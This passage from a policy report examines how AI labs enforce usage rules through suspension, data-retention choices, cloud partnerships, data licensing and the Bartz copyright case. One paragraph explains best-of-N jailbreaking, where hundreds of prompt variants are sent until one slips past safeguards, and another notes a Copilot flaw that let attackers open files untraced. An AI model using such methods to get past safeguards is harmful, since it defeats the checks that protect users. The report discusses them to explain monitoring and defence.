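Labs can suspend a customer without going to court first, which is their best answer to these weaknesses. The customer can challenge the decision afterwards, but by then the misuse through that account has stopped. This contractual permission to act quickly probably matters more in practice than the right to damages.

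Documentation for GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in 2025, shows how the company can apply this power in stages. OpenAI sorts requests by risk. If an organisation repeatedly reaches the high-risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access to the model. The warning period gives a careless developer time to find and remove the user responsible, but it also alerts a developer who is the abuser that OpenAI has noticed.

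Suspension also depends on someone finding the breach first. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes three ways to find breaches: automated detection, reports from users and others, and review by staff. How well each works depends on the kind of breach.

If the tutoring app is for 12-year-olds and answers a question with a graphic description of self-harm, it violates OpenAI's policy against exposing minors to such content. A classifier may flag the passage, but similar text might be acceptable in a novel for adults, and the classifier can't detect that the reader is 12 unless the conversation or the developer's instructions indicate it. In 2020 OpenAI would have asked who the end users were before the app went live, but now it may find out from a complaint after a child has read the answer.

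Even when the lab acts, suspension has limits. It removes the service from every school and family using the app, including those that had no trouble. The developer can move to another lab's model or download one whose weights are public. The lab loses revenue whenever it suspends a paying customer, so it faces the same conflict of interest as Google's deal committee.

### Zero retention and later investigations

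Some customers, such as banks and hospitals, want the lab to keep none of their data because stored prompts can leak, so labs offer approved customers zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company doesn't keep these customers' prompts or the model's responses after processing a request, and that its staff can't review them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* reports that OpenAI may still keep images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, for manual review and reporting.

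The lab can still check each request as it arrives, but it can't review past requests. If researchers discover a new kind of attack in March, the lab can't search February's traffic for it. If a journalist reports that a customer has been misusing the model, the lab may have no record to confirm or refute the story.

Anthropic keeps slightly more. Even under zero-retention agreements, it stores the results of its safety classifiers, and it can store the text itself where it needs to comply with the law or combat misuse. From the classifier results, an investigator might learn that a customer's requests had been flagged forty times in a week, but not whether the customer was planning an attack or writing a course on computer security.

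Some misuse is hard to detect from any single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. If, for illustration, each version had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 300 attempts would succeed about 95% of the time. Anyone who could read all 300 together would recognise the attack, but a system that judges each request alone has only isolated attempts to evaluate, most of which fail.

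Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, in force since 9 June 2026, makes that possible for the models it calls Covered Models. These include Mythos, which only approved partners can use, and Fable, the generally available version with extra safeguards. The rule applies even to customers with zero-retention agreements, because Anthropic's service terms let it override those agreements for any model it places in this category. A bank that has negotiated zero retention can accept the rule or stay on older models.

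The rule also applies to customers who buy through cloud companies. Anthropic normally can't see what customers send to its models on Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. For Covered Models, it may review that data for safety, but the data stays in the cloud company's systems.

Anthropic has limited which of its staff can read conversations. Automated systems do the first review, and only a small group of approved people can read a conversation, through a controlled process, for example after those systems have flagged it. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. If an attacker spread a campaign over three months and nothing was flagged, the data from the first weeks could be deleted before the campaign ended.

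On 19 August 2026 OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests without giving OpenAI the text. The data can stay on the customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI can store it encrypted, with keys the customer holds. In both cases OpenAI receives only a narrow safety signal. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the system with Anthropic's rule.

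The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is smaller than it first appears. In its developer documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention, which is close to the power Anthropic used in June. Anthropic's own customer-cloud system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, followed in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promises customers "complete privacy" under this system, which overstates the privacy they get, since Anthropic's automated systems still scan the logs. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models* page, the interim offer of zero retention on the Fable models is for customers' internal business applications. Real-time classifiers still check those requests, and Anthropic can withdraw the offer if it finds misuse.

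Both designs restore some of the lab's ability to detect patterns, but they help less with investigation. A lab that receives a warning without the text must either suspend the customer based on the warning alone or ask the customer to explain. Refusing outright would breach Anthropic's terms, but a customer that is itself the wrongdoer has an incentive to delay or provide edited logs.

Checking each request separately may be good enough for older and weaker models, and not keeping the data protects privacy. The case for keeping data gets stronger as a model becomes more useful to a determined attacker. Anthropic's decision to limit the rule to its most capable models is consistent with this.

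### Uses that still need approval

OpenAI has kept individual approval for some customers and extended it to others. The 2025 policy required it for national security and intelligence work, and the 2026 version adds law enforcement. OpenAI may also allow a particular partner to do something the policy otherwise forbids, and may put the conditions in writing. It considers who the partner is, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. Developers with GPT-3 applications had to answer questions about much the same things in 2020.

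Since November 2026, companies that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models have also needed prior approval. This applies to a platform that passes other people's requests straight to the model, because OpenAI may otherwise not know who is sending them. A shop doesn't need approval merely for building a model into its customer-service chat.

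## Partners that hold or resell the model, 2019 to 2026

DoorDash, an American food delivery company, built a voice assistant on Anthropic's Claude, which it got through Bedrock, Amazon's platform for renting AI models. The example appears in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer regulator. If the assistant gives a caller a harmful answer, the caller will complain to DoorDash. The requests pass through Amazon's systems, where Anthropic normally can't read them. If Anthropic sold access directly, it could check its own logs and suspend the account, but here it may need Amazon's help to do either.

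A partner that builds a model into its own product can see activity that the lab can't. Microsoft's 2026 transparency report describes a flaw in Copilot, the company's AI assistant. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the customer's audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million entries in a separate set of logs and found no evidence of harm to customers. A company that supplied only the underlying model probably couldn't have run that search, because it wouldn't have the records of who opened which file.

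A lab and its partner sometimes share what they know about misuse. OpenAI and Microsoft, for example, jointly disclosed that state-backed groups had abused OpenAI's models. But a lab that relies on a partner's logs needs the partner to look for misuse and report what it finds.

### Microsoft's rights over OpenAI's models

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. It later built a supercomputer solely for OpenAI, and by October 2024 it had reportedly invested $13.75 billion. Relying on one company for both money and computing power makes it harder for a lab to insist on safety terms.

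OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft may have weakened one of OpenAI's safety commitments. OpenAI's charter promised to stop competing with and help another developer that came close to safely building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. According to Tech Brew's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, this "merge and assist" clause was the top safety demand in the negotiations for Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic. The summary says he discovered as the deal closed that Microsoft could veto any such merger.

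The account comes from Amodei's notes, and he now runs a competitor, so it may be one-sided. If it is right, an investor that stood to lose money from a merger could prevent OpenAI from keeping its promise to stop racing. Readers of OpenAI's charter would not have known about the veto, because it was in a private contract.

Microsoft's licence also gave it a good deal of independence. In November 2023, after OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation", as well as the people, computing power and data to do so. OpenAI can cut off an ordinary API customer by refusing its requests, but it probably could not have cut off Microsoft in the same way, because the models ran in Microsoft's data centres and Microsoft had a legal right to use them.

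### The joint safety board and the test in India

The two companies had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review releases. Microsoft described it in a submission to the UK government before the 2023 AI Safety Summit. The board's processes dated from 2021. A model that reached an agreed capability threshold needed a review before its first release or before a partner put it into a product. Staff prepared files for the board showing how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, with results from adversarial testing and, where appropriate, from outside evaluators. Microsoft then ran its own review of each product, because a search engine and a coding tool built on the same model can fail in different ways.

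This design is sensible because the lab knows the model best and the partner knows the product best, so each can catch problems the other would miss. Microsoft said the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

The *New Yorker* investigation, published in April 2026 and based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents, found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on the public before the board cleared it. According to Madhyamam Online's summary, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft quietly put the model into its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without users knowing. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test.

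Microsoft's 2023 statement doesn't contradict this, because the board could have reviewed GPT-4 after the Indian test and before the general release in March 2023. A review before release can change or stop a product, but a review after a public test comes too late for the people who have already used it. Users in the Indian test also had no reason to report a strange answer as the fault of a new model.

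If the report is accurate, the board failed in this case because it could not enforce its decisions. Microsoft had a working model and a search engine to put it in. Microsoft's description of the board includes no penalty for going ahead without approval. OpenAI could have asked for a technical control, such as a key that only the board could release, or for a contract term that delayed Microsoft's access to the next model after an unapproved launch. Microsoft might well have refused either, because it was paying for the computers.

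Microsoft has since adopted its own framework for powerful models. It says in its OECD filing that a model rated high or critical risk, for example because it could help someone build a biological weapon, must go through further review and get stronger safeguards before deployment. This may be a stricter test than the board's, but Microsoft still judges its own launches, a weakness the joint board was supposed to fix.

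### The end of the AGI clause

The early agreements also included a clause that would have let OpenAI stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue once OpenAI reached AGI, according to Verdict's *Microsoft, OpenAI revise partnership to end exclusive AI model rights*. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a financial reason to deny that OpenAI had reached it.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel would have to verify that OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified this or until 2030, whichever came first.

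Six months later they dropped the idea. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the AGI clause is gone. Microsoft (2026) summarises the amended agreement of 27 April:

- Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".
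- OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud company, though they normally appear first on Microsoft's Azure.

The change removes a financial stake from a technical judgement, which should make that judgement more honest. The main rights also now end on fixed dates, regardless of the state of the technology. Suppose OpenAI built a system in 2028 that it thought too dangerous to share. Microsoft's summary mentions no term that would let OpenAI withhold the system from Microsoft, and it doesn't mention the Deployment Safety Board. The full contract may cover both, but outsiders can't check.

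Now that exclusivity has ended, OpenAI can more easily leave a host that ignores its advice, but it may also have to assess the security and monitoring of several hosts instead of one.

### What cloud partners get for their money

Unlike most outsiders, the FTC can demand to see the contracts. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. The published version of the FTC staff's report is heavily redacted and often attributes a term only to "at least one" partnership, so readers can rarely tell which one. The staff were studying competition and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, but several of their findings also matter for safety.

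Some cloud partners gained access to the lab's decision-making. At least one partnership gave the cloud company's executives a right to be consulted, and at least one provided for advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft also had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024. When Microsoft gave up the seat, OpenAI said it would start holding regular meetings with stakeholders, in part to strengthen collaboration on safety and security. A partner could use such access to raise a safety concern early or to press for an earlier launch.

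At least one contract effectively barred the lab from releasing a new model through its own API before the partner's cloud had it. This could make a cautious release harder. A lab might prefer to start with its own customers, whose traffic it can watch, and give the model to a cloud partner a month later. Under a contract like this, it would have to launch everywhere at once or find another way to limit the first release.

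FTC staff found that cloud companies could see details of model design, development methods and confidential financial figures, and in one case customer numbers for the lab's own API. At least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other's teams, and a company called this exchange "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Each of these employees could leak a lab's methods, so the lab has to trust the partner's vetting or do its own.

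At least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. Labs treat this as abuse when ordinary customers do it, and their standard terms mostly forbid it, but an investor with enough bargaining power can obtain a contractual right to do it. If the partner's new model gains the original's skills without its safeguards, the harm is to safety as well as to the lab's business.

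Leaving such a partner is expensive. Anthropic had reportedly committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's, and moving a model to different chips takes engineering work. A lab that lost confidence in its host's security would have to weigh that against its remaining commitments. Labs therefore have good reason to settle security standards and audit rights before committing to spend.

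### Who applies the usage policy

Three current arrangements give suppliers very different amounts of control.

Customers who use Claude through Amazon or Google still have to follow Anthropic's usage policy, but the cloud company holds the accounts and the traffic, so it does most of the day-to-day enforcement. Anthropic has the right to review traffic for its strongest models, called Covered Models, so it relies less on the cloud company to enforce the policy for them. That arrangement is still awkward for some sensitive customers, such as the government agencies that use Claude Gov on partners' platforms.

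Apple and Google announced in January 2026 that Google's Gemini models would form the basis of Apple's next generation of models, which power features such as the Siri assistant. They said those features would continue to run on Apple's devices and Private Cloud Compute, servers designed so that even Apple can't read what users ask. Under that design, Google can't see the conversations. If someone uses Siri to plan a fraud, Apple would have to prevent it, but Apple has deliberately limited what it can see. Most of the protection therefore has to come from training the model to refuse and from filters that run as the request arrives. The companies have not published the contract, so its terms on misuse, and any right Google has to object to a feature, are unknown.

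With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights and anyone can download them. FTC staff describe openness as a spectrum that depends partly on whether the licence restricts how people use, change or pass on the model. Meta's Llama 2 licence, for example, lists forbidden uses, while the widely used Apache 2.0 licence does not. Meta could end the licence of someone who broke the rules, but it would have to find out first, and that person's copy of the model would still work.

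Hosts can restore some control over how a model is used. Microsoft reported in 2023 that it had switched on its content filter by default for Llama 2 models on its platform. A fraudster can avoid that filter by running the model on a rented server or a powerful home computer. The same freedom also lets a hospital run the model without sending patients' records to anyone.

The table sets out the practical position. Parts of it are inferences from where the model runs, since the full contracts are private.

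| | Claude on Amazon's or Google's cloud | Gemini in Apple products | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The cloud company | Apple | Anyone with a copy |
| Who can look for misuse | The cloud company, and Anthropic for Covered Models | Apple, as far as its privacy design allows | Whoever hosts the copy |
| Who can cut off a user | The cloud company | Apple | The host, on its own servers only |
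| Who applies the usage policy | The cloud company, under rules Anthropic writes | Apple, under its contract with Google | The host, if it chooses to |

If a row names only the partner, the supplier has to rely on the contract. A reviewer could ask for a deadline for reporting serious misuse, a named person who can disable a feature at night, and a right to see test results before each major launch. These terms wouldn't help with open weights, for which the only real review takes place before publication.

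### Google, Character.AI and the lawsuits

A supplier can also be sued over a partner's product. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked on LaMDA, a conversational model, as engineers at Google. According to a later lawsuit, they asked to release it publicly in 2021, and Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left and founded Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play fictional characters or celebrities. In May 2023 Google began providing the start-up with cloud services, including specialised chips, in return for a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's model, and it rehired both founders.

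Google was the buyer of that licence. The claims against it rested mainly on what it had allegedly supplied earlier.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had become deeply attached to Character.AI's chatbots and died by suicide that February, aged 14. Google asked the judge to dismiss the claims against it, arguing that it had neither made nor distributed the app. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed those claims to proceed on two legal theories. A judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true at that stage, so the ruling is not a finding that Google did anything wrong.

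Under the first theory, Google was like the supplier of a faulty car part. The judge said Google would not be liable on this theory merely because Character.AI had used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. If so, Google might have taken a substantial part in building its models into the finished product.

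The other theory was that Google had knowingly helped Character.AI do wrong. Garcia pointed to Google's internal research on the dangers of LaMDA as evidence that it knew about the defect. The judge also contrasted Google's services with Twitter's in a US Supreme Court case, where Twitter had offered terrorists only what it offered everyone. Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character.AI's needs, which made them look more like substantial help.

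Google strongly disagreed, and a spokesperson told Law360 that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). No court will decide the point in this case, because the defendants settled Garcia's case and four others in January 2026, on terms that were not immediately available (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*).

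Under the ruling, a cloud company that rents out standard computing is in a safer legal position than one that tailors its services to a risky app. A supplier's own safety research can also become evidence that it knew of the danger, but writing less down would leave the next reviewer ignorant and users no safer. A supplier that has already judged a technology unfit for release should ask why a partner's version would be safer, and make its help conditional on the answer. For an app open to children, the conditions might include age checks and a tested response to talk of self-harm.

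It's unclear whether anyone at Google was responsible for questioning a deal to provide chips for a start-up's own chatbot. Google said its cloud deal review committee looked at custom AI that Google itself would build for a client. The chip deal might not have qualified for review, even though the start-up's founders had allegedly failed to win Google's approval for a similar product two years earlier.

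A partner can also run out of money, as Character.AI's later history shows. The company stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots in late 2025. In October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy and agreed to sell some of its assets to Disney for $20 million. Siegler (2026) reports the sale with some disbelief in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*, given what Google had paid two years earlier. Suppliers often rely on an indemnity from the partner. Whether Character.AI owed Google one is not public, but an indemnity from a bankrupt company is worth little. Insurance, or money set aside in advance, would be safer.

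A buyer of Character.AI might want its users' conversations. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* that a coalition of 40 attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, wanted any buyer to honour users' decisions to opt out. They pointed to 2.1 million US accounts whose holders had said they were under 18. On 3 December 2026, Dent identified the buyer of the remaining business as Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, and called it a mystery company.

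## Licences and lawful sources for training data, 2023 to 2026

A lab that wanted Character.AI's old conversations for training would first have to find out whether the seller could lawfully pass them on. The same applies to any dataset it gets from an outside source.

A seller often doesn't hold the rights to everything in its archive. A newspaper usually owns the articles its staff wrote, but perhaps not a freelancer's essay or an agency photograph. Users of a social platform typically keep the copyright in their posts and give the platform a licence, which may not cover supplying the posts to an AI company. A reviewer can pick a sample of items, ask for the contract or terms behind each one, and leave out any category for which the seller can't document its rights. The seller will normally also promise in its contract with the lab that it holds the rights, which helps the lab recover money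 after a claim but isn't evidence that the rights exist.

Copyright permission doesn't resolve privacy questions. As the Royal Free agreement showed, an organisation can hold records lawfully and still have no good basis for sending them all to an AI company. The lab needs to know what the seller told the people whose information is in the data, whether that covered training, and what to do if one of them later asks to have their information removed.

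Some material is unsuitable for training, whoever owns it. Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime, so the seller has to scan the files before a lab downloads them. A scientific publisher may lawfully sell papers on growing dangerous viruses, but a model trained on them could be more useful to someone planning an attack.

### What a data licence allows

Publishers can license training and display separately. Training means using an article to adjust the model's weights, while display means a chatbot looks up an article and shows the user an extract or a summary. A lab with permission only to train shouldn't assume it can also show articles to users.

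Many of the best-known deals since 2023 cover both training and the display of content in answers. In December 2023 the German publisher Axel Springer agreed that OpenAI could train on its journalism and that ChatGPT could summarise its articles, including some behind a paywall, with attribution and links. Attribution is practical for display because the system can keep track of which article it retrieved. It is much harder for training, since an answer may draw on millions of documents and there is no dependable way to credit any one of them.

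Most of the full contracts are private, but companies that sell shares to the public have to tell investors about important deals. Reddit disclosed in its February 2024 prospectus that it had signed data licences worth a total of $203 million, with terms of two to three years. Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced in May 2024 that its agreement with Microsoft was non-exclusive, limited verbatim extracts and included payments until 2027. A non-exclusive licence lets the publisher sell the same archive to other labs. An exclusive licence would keep the material from competitors, but the lab would have to compensate the publisher for all the sales it gave up.

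Much less is public about audit and deletion. A publisher could fairly easily check a chatbot's display of its articles using a log of which ones the chatbot retrieved. To check whether the articles were used in training, it would need the lab's records of what went into each model. Labs guard these records closely, so it is more realistic to have an independent auditor check them.

If a two-year licence requires the lab only to delete "the data" when it ends, the parties can disagree about whether the lab may keep selling a model it trained in the first year. A careful contract would deal separately with the data files, the models already trained on them, and any new models the lab builds from those models.

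### How Anthropic acquired its books

*Bartz v. Anthropic* provides an unusually detailed public record of how a lab acquired data. The authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in his *Order on Fair Use* in June 2025.

In early 2021 Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books that he knew were pirated. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate site. In July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from another, the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Anthropic could have bought books, but chief executive Dario Amodei wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog".

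Anthropic later became less keen on training with pirated books, for legal reasons, but it kept the files. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. Turvey emailed major publishers about licences that spring, then let the conversations lapse. Alsup thought Turvey might have reached agreements if he had continued the talks, as another large technology company soon did with a major publisher.

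Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on millions of printed books, often second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. The scans joined pirated files in a central library that Anthropic intended to keep forever. Engineers chose sets of books for particular models, but Anthropic kept the rest too, including books it had decided never to train on. The library had no internal controls on who could open the books or what they could do with them.

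### Three uses and two answers

Fair use is a US rule that allows some copying without the copyright owner's permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market. Anthropic argued that it had copied the books for one purpose, training, and that this purpose excused every step. Alsup treated the copies as having different uses and judged each use separately.

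| What Anthropic did | Fair use? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copied books to train models | Yes | The models learned to produce new text and gave users no infringing copies |
| Scanned printed books it had bought | Yes | One digital copy replaced one paper copy, and nobody outside the company received it |
| Kept pirated books in a permanent library | No | The files took the place of copies Anthropic could have paid for |

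The authors argued that training made the model memorise their work. Alsup accepted this for the purposes of the ruling and still found the training fair, comparing it to a person who reads widely and then writes something new. His conclusion depended on the fact that Anthropic ran filters between the model and its users, and that the authors didn't claim Claude had given anyone an infringing copy. Alsup said the case would be different if the outputs had been infringing.

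He thought the authors had a stronger point about necessity, since Anthropic could have trained on other books, or on none, and paid staff writers for examples of good prose. But a model needs billions of words, and the legal test is whether the copying was reasonably necessary, not strictly necessary.

Alsup held that Anthropic's plans for later use did not excuse pirating books for its library. He doubted that a company could ever justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it trained on the file at once and then deleted it, but he didn't have to decide this because Anthropic had kept all the files. He also held that buying a copy later did not undo the earlier piracy.

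Alsup's fair-use ruling doesn't bind other judges, because it came from a trial court, and the settlement meant that no appeal court reviewed it. Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, made it sound firmer than that when she said it "remains the law today", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*. A judge in Delaware had already rejected fair use for a company that used a competitor's legal database to train its own legal search tool. Alsup distinguished that case because the tool did not generate new text and did the same job as the database.

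If the ruling is right, a lab can buy a second-hand book, scan it and train on it without paying the author. Labs still have good reasons to sign licences. The ruling doesn't give them access to articles behind a paywall or a daily feed of new ones, and it doesn't permit a chatbot to show users long extracts. It also has no force outside the United States.

### The $1.5 billion settlement

The parties settled before a trial on damages due in December 2025, filing the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) on 5 September. Alsup has since retired, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

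Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, plus interest, for 482,460 works. That is about $3,000 each before costs, or four times the usual statutory minimum of $750. The maximum for deliberate infringement is $150,000 a work, or about $72 billion for the same list. Some authors objected that the settlement was too small. Martínez-Olguín replied that they hadn't realistically weighed the risk of losing at trial or on appeal.

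By April 2026 owners had claimed 440,490 of the works. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) estimates a payment of $3,127 for each claimed work after lawyers' fees and expenses. Authors whose publishing contracts are still in force generally split this with the publisher and receive about $1,560. For comparison, HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 a book in late 2024 for a three-year training licence. If a used copy cost $10, pirating a book cost Anthropic about 300 times as much as buying it would have.

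The settlement covers far fewer works than the seven million files Anthropic downloaded. Many files were duplicates, and a book qualified only if it had a standard identification number and its owner had registered the copyright in time. Alsup had also left Books3 out of the class because its poor metadata made titles and authors too hard to identify, which probably reduced what Anthropic had to pay.

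In return, the owners gave up claims about Anthropic's past copying, storage and training. They kept any claims about what its models produce and about its conduct after 25 August 2025. The settlement doesn't license Anthropic to train on the same books in future.

Anthropic also promised to destroy the files it took from LibGen and PiLiMi, and all copies of them, within 30 days of final judgment, except for files it has a legal duty to preserve. That exception could matter because other copyright owners are still suing the company and may need the files as evidence. Anthropic can keep the scans of books it bought. It must certify the deletion in writing to the authors' lawyers, so the public may never see the certificate.

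The case was not quite over by late 2026. Two law firms appealed over fees in August, and a class member unhappy with the settlement appealed on 31 August. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website nevertheless listed the week of 23 November as the expected date for the first payments, which would cover about 70% of each award.

About 350 owners had opted out, withdrawing 1,802 works. According to AI Central's *Just Take the Cash*, authors who opted out sued six AI developers together in December 2025. They argue that a company downloading books through a torrent network also distributes them, because the software passes pieces of each file to other users. Meta has argued in its own case that this sharing is an unavoidable part of the technology and that fair use should cover it. If the authors win, two labs with identical files could owe different amounts because of the software they used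 to download them.

### Checking how the data was acquired

A review that starts only when someone asks for a contract would have missed these downloads, because there was no seller and nothing to sign. A founder of the company did much of the downloading himself. Labs need the same check for free data as for paid data, with a reviewer who can say no to senior staff.

The check also has to apply to each copy. Anthropic held pirated and purchased copies of some of the same books, and Alsup treated them differently. A useful record would therefore list each file, not just each title, with its source, the date it was obtained, who approved it, the terms that applied, and the training runs that used it.

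The last item would have helped Anthropic in court. Anthropic argued that it needed the pirated copies for training, but resisted disclosing which ones it had used. It had given the plaintiffs a spreadsheet of its training mixtures and then took it back. Alsup held the gaps against Anthropic. Poor metadata may have kept Books3 out of the settlement, but relying on poor records would be a bad strategy, since a lab without records can't prove its innocence.

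Whether to keep files deserves a separate decision from whether to train on them. One internal document said there was "no compelling reason to delete a book", but the permanent library was the use that Alsup refused to excuse. A lab might reasonably keep a small, locked archive to show what it trained on. It is much harder to justify leaving millions of unused files open to any engineer who wants them.

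If a data broker got its books from a pirate site, paying the broker doesn't make those copies lawful. The reviewer should ask for evidence of the original purchase or licence, and should be suspicious of a collection priced far below what its contents would cost separately.

### Why deletion leaves the model unchanged

Destroying a library does not change a model that has already trained on it. During training, the computer repeatedly takes a batch of text, measures the model's errors in predicting the next fragment, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them. After millions of these steps, no particular set of weights holds one novel, so the novel can't be removed by deleting some of them. Subtracting the changes the novel directly caused wouldn't work either, because those changes affected every later step.

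The reliable remedy is to retrain without the disputed data, starting from a version of the model that was never trained on it. For a large model this can be extremely expensive. Researchers have developed cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, which adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on certain material. It is hard to prove that these methods have removed all of the material's influence. An output filter can stop a model from reproducing a book, but the book's influence stays in the weights.

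One objector in *Bartz* asked for Anthropic's models to be deleted, but Martínez-Olguín rejected the request as beyond the scope of the settlement. She also pointed to Anthropic's statement that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of its commercially released models. If that is correct, destroying the files is a more complete remedy than it would otherwise be. Alsup had found, however, that Anthropic trained various models on parts of all three pirated collections, LibGen, PiLiMi and Books3. Both can be true if Anthropic never commercially released the models trained on LibGen and PiLiMi. Neither Anthropic's statement nor its duty to destroy files covers Books3.

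US regulators have sometimes gone further and required companies to delete models or algorithms. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures, after alleging that it had misled those users. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data it had allegedly collected from children without proper parental consent.

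These orders remove the advantage a company gained from the data, which a fine might not do. They are easier to impose when the model is small and the data was central to it. A face-recognition tool built on unlawfully used photographs depends almost entirely on them, whereas a disputed archive might be a tiny fraction of a language model's training data. A regulator would then have to decide whether that fraction justifies destroying a product many people depend on. Labs can make the choice less drastic by saving a copy of the weights before training on doubtful data, and by doing that training late and separately.

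### What EU law makes labs record

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to publish a summary of their training content. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says the summary should help copyright holders and others exercise their rights.

Developers must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which the Commission calls a "common minimal baseline". The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that they must name the websites that supplied the most data. Slaughter and May, another law firm, notes that they can disclose less about licensed data. This protects commercial terms but makes it harder for a freelancer to discover that a newspaper has sold their articles.

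A developer must publish the summary by the time it puts a new model on the EU market. For models already on the market when the duty began, developers have until 2 August 2027. The Commission's AI Office was not due to gain enforcement powers until 2 August 2026, so compliance in the first year depended largely on developers acting without the threat of a penalty.

The EU's code of practice for these models is voluntary, unlike the template (WilmerHale, *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*). Developers that sign its copyright chapter agree to keep a copyright policy and obey machine-readable opt-outs from web crawling. They also agree not to bypass paywalls and to avoid sites that European courts or authorities have found to infringe copyright persistently. Under the transparency chapter, they document how they obtained and selected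 their data, and regulators can ask for the documents.

The code's rules on sources mainly cover web crawling. They are little help to a reviewer questioning a data broker, and a lab that follows them still needs its own checks on purchased collections.

The public summary has a different gap, because it covers only the content a developer used to train a particular model. If Anthropic is right that LibGen and PiLiMi were never in its commercial models, those models' summaries wouldn't have to list either collection, even though keeping the files cost the company $1.5 billion. A reviewer would learn of such a library only from an internal record of everything the lab acquires, including files it never trains on.

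## Commissioned benchmarks and research partnerships, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 OpenAI paid for 300 mathematics problems meant for testing models, not training them. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, produced the problems with the help of more than 60 mathematicians. This set became the core of FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). Epoch kept almost all of the problems unpublished because a model that has seen the answers in training can score well without being good at mathematics.

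Epoch introduced the math benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI's support. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25.2% on it, while earlier models had solved no more than 2%. Epoch acknowledged the support the same day in a footnote to a revised version of its paper, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

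### What OpenAI received

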